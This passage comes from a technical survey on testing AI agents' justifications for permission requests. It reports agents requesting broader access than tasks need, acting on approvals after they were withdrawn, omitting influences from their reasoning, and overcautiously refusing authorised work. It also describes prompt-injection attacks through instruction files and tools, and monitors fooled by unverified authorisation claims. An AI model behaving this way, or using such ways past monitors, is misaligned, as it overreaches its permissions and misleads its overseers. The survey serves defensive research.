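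*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test for free-text explanations, called counterfactual simulatability. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another model writes related questions, and people use the explanation to predict how the first model would answer them, or say that they can't tell. Precision is the share of their predictions that match the first model's answers.

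In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly would not be hard to find.

On yes/no questions that required several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model defend answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. They also found that people often disagreed about what an explanation implied.

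The "can't tell" answers may be as useful to a permission checker as the precision score. A justification is probably templated if readers can't tell from it whether the agent would still request the permission after any of the relevant changes to the case.

These early studies used models that are now long out of date, and they didn't all measure how well an observer could predict the answers without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues include that baseline. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

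gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 70% of answers without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on yes/no judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

The share of explanations that misled every observer ranged from about 6% for the better models to 15% for the smallest. For example, GPT-5.2's explanation for letting a car continue towards four men was that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the sexes of the two groups were reversed.

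Mayne and colleagues also ran a kind of swap test, replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer to the same question. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. So most of the useful content was what any capable model would say about the case, and only a small part was specific to the model that made the decision. Such explanations are still good enough for testing case-dependence, where the facts of the case matter more than which model reports them.

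The measured benefit depends on who is judging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger one could already predict more without help. A very capable judge with the full job log might work out why the agent needs write access without reading B, and B would then appear to add nothing. The tester should give the judge only what the actual reviewer will see.

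Hong and Roth also tested 28 people. With explanations, the participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The model judge made the same guess as the participants only about 60% of the time. An organisation that uses a model in place of its reviewers should first check the model's answers against theirs.

Polished writing seems to contribute little. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a model rewrote the most important piece of evidence as fluent prose, which barely improved an observer's predictions. Plain sentences built from a template helped substantially more when they contained the right evidence. A fixed form where the agent enters the blocked step, the relevant records and the access it lacks could therefore produce useful justifications, even though they would all look alike.

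Nearly all of this work uses questions with a small set of possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

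Results from artificial set-ups can also be too optimistic. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to give more predictive reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points when the researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 on more general questions. A permission test that relies on a few obvious planted facts could overstate an agent's performance in the same way.

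### How the tests treat routine requests

All three tests could wrongly penalise the standard recovery text (E) if the tester expects every justification to identify a single case.

| Test | What it needs | Result for A | Result for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Several comparable cases; a judge who understands the work | No better than chance | Finds the kind of crash but not the night |
| Swap | At least one comparable case per justification; a competent judge | Fits every request | Fits other crashes of the same kind |
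| Counterfactual | A safe copy of the system; repeated runs | Never changes | Changes only when the kind of crash changes |

E carries 2 bits in the eight-case example, and B carries 3. The extra bit identifies which of the two nights the request concerns. It doesn't affect the decision, because the database team agreed to the same one-hour grant for every crash of this kind.

For routine requests, the tester should therefore use cases just outside the approved class. Attaching E to the crash caused by a full disk is a useful test if the judge can read the job's log, but swapping E between two crashes that both left stuck orders is not. The counterfactual test is more direct: the tester fills the disk in the copied system, clears the stuck orders and runs the agent again. If the agent still submits E, it fails, even though the database team approved the text.

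## Checking the facts and the need for access

A reader who has only the text has no reason to trust B, the true account of the crash, more than C, the false one. Checking the shop's records quickly shows which is true and also helps determine how much access the agent needs.

### Splitting a justification into claims

A checker splits the justification into separate factual claims, then looks for evidence about each one in records the agent did not write. A language model can split the justification, and ordinary programs can look up much of the evidence.

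| Claim in B | Claim in C | Where to check | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run stopped at 02:14 | The same | The job's log | True | True |
| It left 312 orders marked "in progress" | It left 312 duplicate orders | The orders database | True | False: each order has its own customer and payment |
| The job will not start until someone resets them | The job will not start until the agent deletes them | The job's error message and start-up code | True | False: the job looks only for the mark |
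| The agent's account can only read | The same | The database's permission settings | True | True |

C fails on the two claims that matter most, but a checker that scored justifications by their share of true claims would still give it two out of four. Splitting "left 312 duplicate orders" into "the crash affected 312 orders" and "the orders are duplicates" would raise the score to three out of five without making the request any better. A safer checker would identify the claims the request depends on and reject the request if any of them is false.

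The checker also has to run its own query. If the agent wrote a faulty query that listed every order twice, its transcript would contain genuine database output that appears to support C. A ticket has a similar weakness if the agent opened it or added to it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses a format that would suit permission requests. For each of several common claims, such as "Every external action is logged", it gives a decision rule, the minimum evidence and what that evidence cannot establish. To test whether a log is complete, for example, it calls for comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write. For the stuck orders, the rule could be that the checker's count must match the agent's. A matching count would still not establish that the crash caused all 312 marks, because another program could have set some of them.

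Some claims will have no independent record, and the checker should report these as unchecked rather than false. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends against using the label "verified" on its own. The label should come with the name of the validator, the source of the evidence, how separate the validator is from the agent, and the rule for when to stop checking.

### Testing whether the task needs the access

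All of B's claims could be true and the agent could still be asking for too much. Several kinds of access would let it reset the marks:

| Access | What else the agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Write to every table | Change payments, customer details and prices |
| Write to the orders table | Change or delete any order |
| Update only the column that holds the mark | Set the wrong mark on any order |
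| Run one prepared procedure that resets the marks from a named run | Very little |

A narrower grant also limits the harm from a missed error. If the checker failed to notice that C was false but granted only the right to update one column, the agent could not delete the 312 orders.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to assign a cloud role that grants full administrative control of the account. Claude Code's automated reviewer compared the request with what the role would have granted and blocked the action. Anthropic does not report what justification Claude gave, if any. "I need to assign a role so that this person can see the billing data" would have been true and specific to the task, but it would have applied equally to a read-only role, so the reviewer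 would still have had to check what the role allowed.

This kind of overreach is common in tests. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), 11 models worked on 544 simulated tasks, each of which could be done with any of three narrow tools or three broad ones. In more than 30% of the tasks, six of the models used a broad tool when there were suitable narrow ones they hadn't tried. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

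Temporary faults, such as connection errors, made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but in 35 tasks it turned to one after trying two narrow tools. An agent in that position could truthfully write that the narrower tools had failed. The checker should therefore read the error itself, because a dropped connection, unlike a permission denial, does not support the request.

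The permissions that similar accounts already have are a poor guide to what an agent needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

A more direct approach is to take the access away and see whether the task still succeeds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, do this for the instruction files that coding agents read in a project, which an attacker can use to make an agent ask for unnecessary permissions. In their running example, a developer wants to rename a function, but the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to another machine first. The test has four steps:

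1. A language model turns the file's instructions into a list of separate permissions.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all of them.
3. The agent starts again from the same state with one permission removed.
4. If both results pass the same functional tests, the task did not need that permission.

The method flagged all 314 attack files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. It took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per file on average. Shi and colleagues also check that removing a permission actually removes the access, since another permission may cover the same file. They take the functional tests from outside the instruction file because an attacker could write in that file that the upload is part of the task, which would make the upload count as necessary.

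The shop could apply the same test to a copy of its database by letting the agent update only one column. If the nightly job then starts and the orders are correct, the agent does not need broader write access. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have made a mistake rather than needed broader access. The trial would also show how long the repair takes, which the shop could use to decide how long the grant should last.

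Sometimes no single option is the narrowest. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their cloud services. For about 30% of tasks built from Microsoft's main table and 3.2% of those built from Google's, at least two grants were sufficient and neither contained the other. For example, to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent could use either a grant that covers 286 operations in 10 services, including writing to BigQuery, or a read-only grant that covers 565 operations in 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about unwanted changes or about disclosure.

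Xu recommends that whoever approves the grant also see the alternatives. This seems right, because a reviewer can't tell from a justification for one grant that another exists. The tasks came from the tables, so we don't know how often a working agent would face such a choice.

Models cannot yet dependably work out the right permissions in advance. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it did not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the field has no agreed way to evaluate such methods, and suggests measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

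### Weighing need against safety for each operation

An agent can give a good reason for running a program without knowing what the program does. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes an attack in which a tool checks a code change as advertised but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The agent's request and explanation both look normal. The deletion becomes visible only when the tool calls the operating system to carry it out.

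AgentBouncer works at the level of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. It pauses the calls that a coding agent's tools make and decides on each one before it takes effect. Fixed rules and stored decisions settle nearly all of them. In ordinary runs, only about 8 of some 28,000 decisions per task went to the arbiter, a language model that receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's explanation and the requested operation.

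The arbiter judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe:

- It denies an unsafe operation, however necessary it seems.
- It allows a safe operation that the task clearly needs.
- In between, the weaker the need, the surer the arbiter has to be that the operation is safe.

The decision on the same operation can therefore depend on the task. An agent asked to change the command-line search path may be allowed to add a line to the user's shell start-up file. If the task is to update a project's documentation, the arbiter should deny the same edit, because the task doesn't need it and an attacker could misuse it.

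Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them, which gave 340 attacks. Attackers could put instructions in the task description, supply a malicious tool, plant a script on the machine or hide code in the project. The agent was also working on a real software bug each time. The researchers measured ordinary work on 85 bugs without an attack:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks solved |
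|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed rules, with everything else denied | 0% | 8.24% |

The last row shows why the arbiter is useful. Fixed rules stopped every attack but also kept the agent from editing the project's files. With the arbiter, 3.42% of harmless tool calls had at least one operation denied, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because many programs can keep running without the blocked item. The checks added about 47 seconds to tasks that had taken a minute, and less than half a cent in model costs.

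Thirty-six attacks still succeeded. Most consisted of a step that was not clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Five added malicious code to the shell start-up file; the arbiter could see which file the program was asking to change, but not what it would write. Two got through because a stored decision was too broad.

Stated reasons had some influence on decisions in borderline cases. Attacks succeeded 14.12% of the time when the attacker could add a rationale to the task description, compared with 7.06% for the other two routes. But stated reasons did not get obviously harmful actions approved. When an injected instruction presented a planted script as a mandatory check, the arbiter still denied the script's attempt to overwrite cloud credentials.

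The study covers one agent and 17 categories of attack. System calls also leave out details that matter for the nightly job. When a program opens a direct network connection that doesn't use the web's protocols, as most database programs do, the arbiter receives only the destination machine and port, so resetting 312 orders would look the same as deleting them. A checker for database requests has to read the database command too.

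### When an unchecked claim loses its label

The result of a check has to reach the reviewer unchanged. In larger systems, one model may propose an action, a second summarise the request, a third store a shortened version in memory and a fourth, called a monitor, decide whether to approve it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies what happens when the claim "this action is authorized" reaches the monitor but the warning that nobody has verified it is dropped along the way.

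Hu wrote 40 requests that would be legitimate with proper authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each monitor saw every request in four versions. The table gives the average probability of approval for two of the monitors:

| Condition | What the note added to the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing | 24% | 75% |
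| Label visible | An "unverified" label and a claim of authorisation by the planning agent | 5% | 9% |
| Label lost | The bare claim of authorisation | 60% | 98% |
| Explicitly verified | A "verified" label and the same claim | 61% | 98% |

Both models treated an unlabelled claim almost exactly like a verified one. Even an "unverified" label had little effect on some of the other monitors. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, approved 4% of requests without a claim and 99% of those with a claim marked "unverified".

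Hu then passed labelled claims through a real summariser and a real memory step. With the label intact, three monitors had approved 0% to 5% of the risky requests and rejected 47% to 100% of a separate set of safe requests. After the two steps, they approved 57% to 81% of the risky requests and rejected none of the safe ones. The steps had made the monitors less cautious overall but no better at telling safe requests from risky ones.

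A better summariser kept some wording about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Typical summaries stated the authorisation first and put the caveat in a separate sentence, so it was no longer clear which claim the caveat qualified.

Warning the monitors had mixed results. Hu told six monitors that an authorisation counts only if someone has verified it. Losing the label then made no difference to Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B than before the warning. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many safe requests whose authorisation was labelled "verified".

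Nine of the eleven monitors were open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and one of the other two was GPT-4o-mini, which is also small and old. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how a current reviewer would behave, and a stronger summariser might keep the label in its proper place. But a stronger monitor can't recover a warning that is missing from its input. It could refuse every unlabelled claim, but it would then also refuse legitimate requests that had lost their labels.

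### Storing provenance as data

Hu's recommendation is to keep the status of a claim out of the prose. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and whether anyone verified it. For a version of B with one extra claim, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Checked by | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 orders carry the "in progress" mark | Orders database | Checker's own account | 09:42 | Confirmed |
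| The account can only read | Permission settings | Checker's own account | 09:42 | Confirmed |
| Resetting the marks will not affect customers | Agent | Nobody | None | Unchecked |

Only the checking program can write to the last three columns. If the agent types "VERIFIED" in its justification, the record doesn't change.

Putting information in a structured format is not enough to preserve it if a language model then rewrites it. Hu sent a status field through two summarisers. Llama-3.1-8B kept the warning every time when it was in ordinary prose, but only 10% of the time when it was a data field. Qwen2.5-7B kept about a fifth to a quarter of the prose warnings and more than 80% of the fields. The system should therefore bypass the summariser and show the reviewer the record itself, next to the claim it concerns.

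*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and replaces the written explanation with a structured record. The record contains the proposed change, a snapshot of the system's state, the policy that permits the change, a risk assessment, and limits on the action, resource and time. A reviewer could check each part against another system. The snapshot would expose C, provided the agent had not produced the snapshot itself.

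Provenance also helps establish what the user asked for, since an agent may read an instruction in a document and treat it as part of its task. Wang and Li (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, build two maps of a proposed action. One traces where each detail came from during the agent's work. They build the other from the user's request alone, in a separate context that outside documents cannot influence. A mismatch between the maps is a reason to stop, for example when a bank account number came from an email but the user had specified another source.

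*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of information helps stronger models. It gave ten leading models 135 pairs of tasks. The two requests in each pair were identical, but one fact in the system's records made one authorised and the other unauthorised. That fact might be whether a document's author was a verified colleague, or whether the user had permission for the action. A model had to carry out the authorised request and refuse the unauthorised one.

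Without the records, the two requests in each pair looked identical, and models got 5.8% of the pairs right through random variation alone. With a list of permissions and labels showing the source of each document, they got 49% right. They still failed to complete 37% of the authorised requests, and the reason they gave most often was that the data was sensitive. Siu and colleagues calculate that automatically blocking every unauthorised action would raise the score only to 63%. A program can compare an action with a permission list more reliably than these models did, but overcautious models would still leave authorised work undone.

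### Binding the approval to the action

Checking a request is wasted effort if the agent then does something other than what the user approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, now fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In one such case, OpenClaw ran a command with extra arguments that weren't displayed when the user approved it. In the other five advisories, something changed after the approval. For example, one OpenClaw user's approval of a script still applied after the script's contents had changed.

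Payment systems solved part of this problem earlier. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes how European rules tie the code a payer enters to the amount and payee on the screen, so that changing either invalidates the code. For agents, the paper proposes that a trusted program build the approval screen from the command itself, have the user's phone sign exactly that command, and run nothing else. The agent's description can appear beside the command, marked as untrusted.

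Checking that the agent's command matches the approved one is not enough if the facts have changed since the approval. Suppose the engineer approves a command at 09:50 that clears every "in progress" mark. At 09:55 a colleague resets the 312 orders by hand and restarts the job, which marks new orders as it works through them. The approved command would now interfere with a running job. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a company blocks a vendor after someone has approved payment of its invoice. The paper proposes a system that ties each approval to both the action and the state of the records, and lets the agent use the approval only once.

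Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service that makes the change repeat the check just before making it. The approval must still be in force, the facts behind it must still hold, any earlier steps must have finished, and the action must match exactly. The same approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose one approval is current but covers an old version of a ticket, and another covers the new version but has been withdrawn. A program that checks each condition separately could combine the two and let the change through, even though no valid approval covers it.

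The agent can't be relied on to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through a set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 25 of 36 runs with an action that was no longer authorised when it wasn't told of the change, but did so only once when it was told. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed software bugs and tried to publish the results after their approval had ended without notice. All 12 publications went through when the release service did not recheck the approval, and none did when it checked at the moment of publishing.

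When separate services handle the approval and the change, the approval service can issue a permit that works once, for one exact action. The permit should expire soon, because it may remain usable until then even if the engineer withdraws the approval.

An hour of general write access is much harder to bind in this way, because the agent has not yet written the commands it will run. The database can check only that the role allows each command. In the nightly-job case, the agent could instead write the reset command first and ask for permission to run it once, on the 312 orders that the checker has already counted.

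## Testing whether the stated reason drove the request

D would pass every check on its facts, but the agent's real reason was the comment in the old repair script. A reviewer who approves D therefore learns nothing about when this agent will ask again. Anyone who can edit the script can influence what the agent asks for.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's decision. B and D are equally plausible, but only B is faithful.

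Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by having people rate explanations. People can't see the model's process, so their ratings measure plausibility. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful because its readers make good decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, even though they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Similarly, unfaithful justifications could help the shop's reviewers make excellent decisions.

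Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it misleads. It is more useful to know how often that happens and for which kinds of decision.

A model's account of itself is open to doubt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models cannot access the internal processes that generate their outputs and may explain themselves in ways that please the reader.

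### Adding a cue that changes the answer

A tester can't observe a model's reason directly, but can supply one and see whether the model admits to it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Check whether its explanation acknowledges the cue.

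faithfulness rate = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, which affected the answers but never appeared in the explanations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues instead cut a model's written reasoning short after each sentence and had the model answer at once. If the answer stopped changing after a certain sentence, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest.

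Later experiments mostly use reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The widest recent test, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A person designed the experiments, and an automated system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. Anthropic had written that such tests no longer worked on its newer models because those models rarely used the cues. In these experiments, every model still followed some cues to wrong answers. The newest GPT-5.6 models did so comparatively often and rarely acknowledged it.

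All 30 models acknowledged a cue less often when it pointed to the right answer, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes corrected themselves on a second attempt without using the cue. After the researcher removed the questions where a model could do that, a gap of 19 points remained. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful cues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. This is discouraging for D, because the comment in the script led the agent to a request it did need to make.

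The absolute rates are much less certain. The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, an answer key in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. According to Young, when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned in further training to exploit cues for reward acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

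Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The results for DeepSeek-R1 depended heavily on the method:

| Measurement of DeepSeek-R1 | Cues acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The 2025 Anthropic study | 39% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with keyword rules and then a panel of three models | 94.8% |

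Young's cues were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of judge also affects the result. In the 30-model rerun, Claude 3 Opus rated DeepSeek-R1 much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did on the same transcripts, and its figure was close to the one Anthropic published. An organisation testing its own agents should therefore keep the judge and the cue wording fixed, and rely more on comparisons between conditions than on any single percentage.

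### Cues that reach an agent through a tool

The agent in D found its cue in a file, but most cue experiments put the cue in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two placements. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's politics.

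Gema and colleagues counted the answers that followed the preference although the model's reasoning never recorded a decision to do so:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

The unrecorded share is the percentage of all answers that follow the cue without the reasoning recording the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Among answers that followed the cue, all 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The unrecorded share was 3 to 21 points higher when the cue came from a tool.

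Two changes to the instructions did not fix this. When the researchers told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between messages and tools narrowed for seven models and widened for four. But in four of the seven, unrecorded use of cues in the user's message rose. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference.

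The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers in the transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Access to the reasoning raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

The researchers wrote the tool call in advance, and each model only continued from the result. Adapting to a user's views is also different from seeking extra access. Still, this is the closest controlled evidence to D, and it suggests that an agent is less likely to disclose an influence it picked up while working than one in the user's instruction.

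An agent can also depart from its own reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied agents in a poker simulator that had a correct action for every decision. It tested separately whether an agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action followed from its conclusion, and found very different results for the two steps. The agents sometimes estimated the inputs correctly and restated their own rule, then drew a conclusion that contradicted it. When Anthropic's Haiku did this, it nearly always erred towards caution. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. An agent could similarly work out that permission to update one column is enough and then request more, so a tester should compare the reasoning with the request.

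### Contradictions without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial, and a model might behave differently without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether film A came out before film B and whether film B came out before film A. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times.

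In one pair of questions, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it often answered no again, this time explaining that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

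- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model leaned at least 5 points towards yes or no.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. These models are now old, and the rates for the better ones were already low. Changing the wording may also have changed which facts a model remembered. But in 18% of a typical model's flagged pairs, the model changed its argument without changing the facts it recalled.

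When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much longer reasoning allowance, its rate rose slightly. It had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information when the allowance was short, but with the longer one it answered and sometimes invented reasons. This is worrying because an agent that must fill in a justification field before it can continue is under similar pressure to answer.

A tester could change the circumstances an agent cites for a permission request and see whether it makes the same request for a different reason. Suppose an agent says it needs write access because a repair is urgent. If the tester removes the deadline and the agent now says it needs write access because there is time for a thorough repair, urgency was probably not the reason for the original request.

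### Comparing the facts that mattered with the facts cited

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested every important fact in a question, so they did not have to guess which influence a model's explanation might omit. In an introductory example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never sex.

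Their method has three parts. The causal effect of a fact C is the average change in the model's answers when another model edits that fact in question x:

effect(C) = average of D(P(answer | x with C changed) ‖ P(answer | x))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The implied effect of C is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the actual and implied effects across all the facts in the question, so a score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence.

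One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed and who probably had an eating disorder. The model had to choose her long-term treatment. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the faithfulness score was −0.27:

| Fact about the patient | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

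D would produce a similar table. The comment in the script would have a large effect but never be mentioned, while the stuck orders would have little effect but be mentioned every time.

Across 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, they were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models, all of which are out of date. The method is more useful for showing what a model leaves out of its explanation. On the bias questions, the GPT models often declined to choose between a rich man and a poor man, citing a lack of evidence. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the models frequently did choose, so the sensitive topic had also influenced them.

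### Why the reasoning can still be informative

In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it fails tests like these. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) presents supporting data. When 12 models followed a misleading cue, their reasoning contained words associated with the cue in 88% of cases, so a monitor that searched for those words would usually have found some.

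The cue tests may also be too easy to show when reasoning is reliable. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the professor in its reasoning. When a task needs a long chain of dependent steps, the model has to work through them in its written reasoning, where a monitor can read them. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their task may not need this kind of work. If this argument is right, an agent planning a complicated misuse of database access would probably reveal something in its reasoning, while an agent acting on one line in a script might not.

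Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how the cue test is scored. They argue that a readable account of a model's computation leaves out some of its many simultaneous influences, and they distinguish this incompleteness from unfaithfulness. On multi-step questions, other faithfulness tests accepted many of the explanations that the cue test had rejected, including more than half of them for some models. This seems a fair defence of a justification that omits a minor influence, but it doesn't help D, which omits the one thing that would have produced the request by itself.

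OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) puts the question in a more practical form. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains, monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of evaluation in OpenAI's work:

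| Evaluation | What the monitor must work out | Example for the nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted influence affected the response | Did the script's comment lead to the request? |
| Process | Which steps the model needed to solve the task | Did the agent check the orders before asking? |
| Outcome property | A property of the final response | Will the agent ask for more access than it needs? |

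Intervention evaluations need care, because a model might have given the same response without the planted influence. *Learning to Be Monitored* criticises one of OpenAI's measures on this ground: a higher score does not necessarily mean that the monitor has become better at detecting the responses that the influence caused. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for the problem:

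score = share of cued successes that the monitor attributes to the cue ÷ smallest share that the cue must have caused

The score has a maximum of 1. The lower part of the fraction comes from comparing success rates with and without the cue.

An admission in the reasoning, such as "The script says to get write access first", gives a reviewer good evidence about D, but the absence of one shows very little. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning is more useful for finding grounds to distrust an answer than for certifying one.

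### From private reasoning to a written justification

Most of this research concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A justification is shorter, and the agent writes it for a reader who can refuse the request. Young's comparison of reasoning with visible answers is therefore especially relevant. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading cue:

| Where the model mentioned the cue | Share of cases |
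|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

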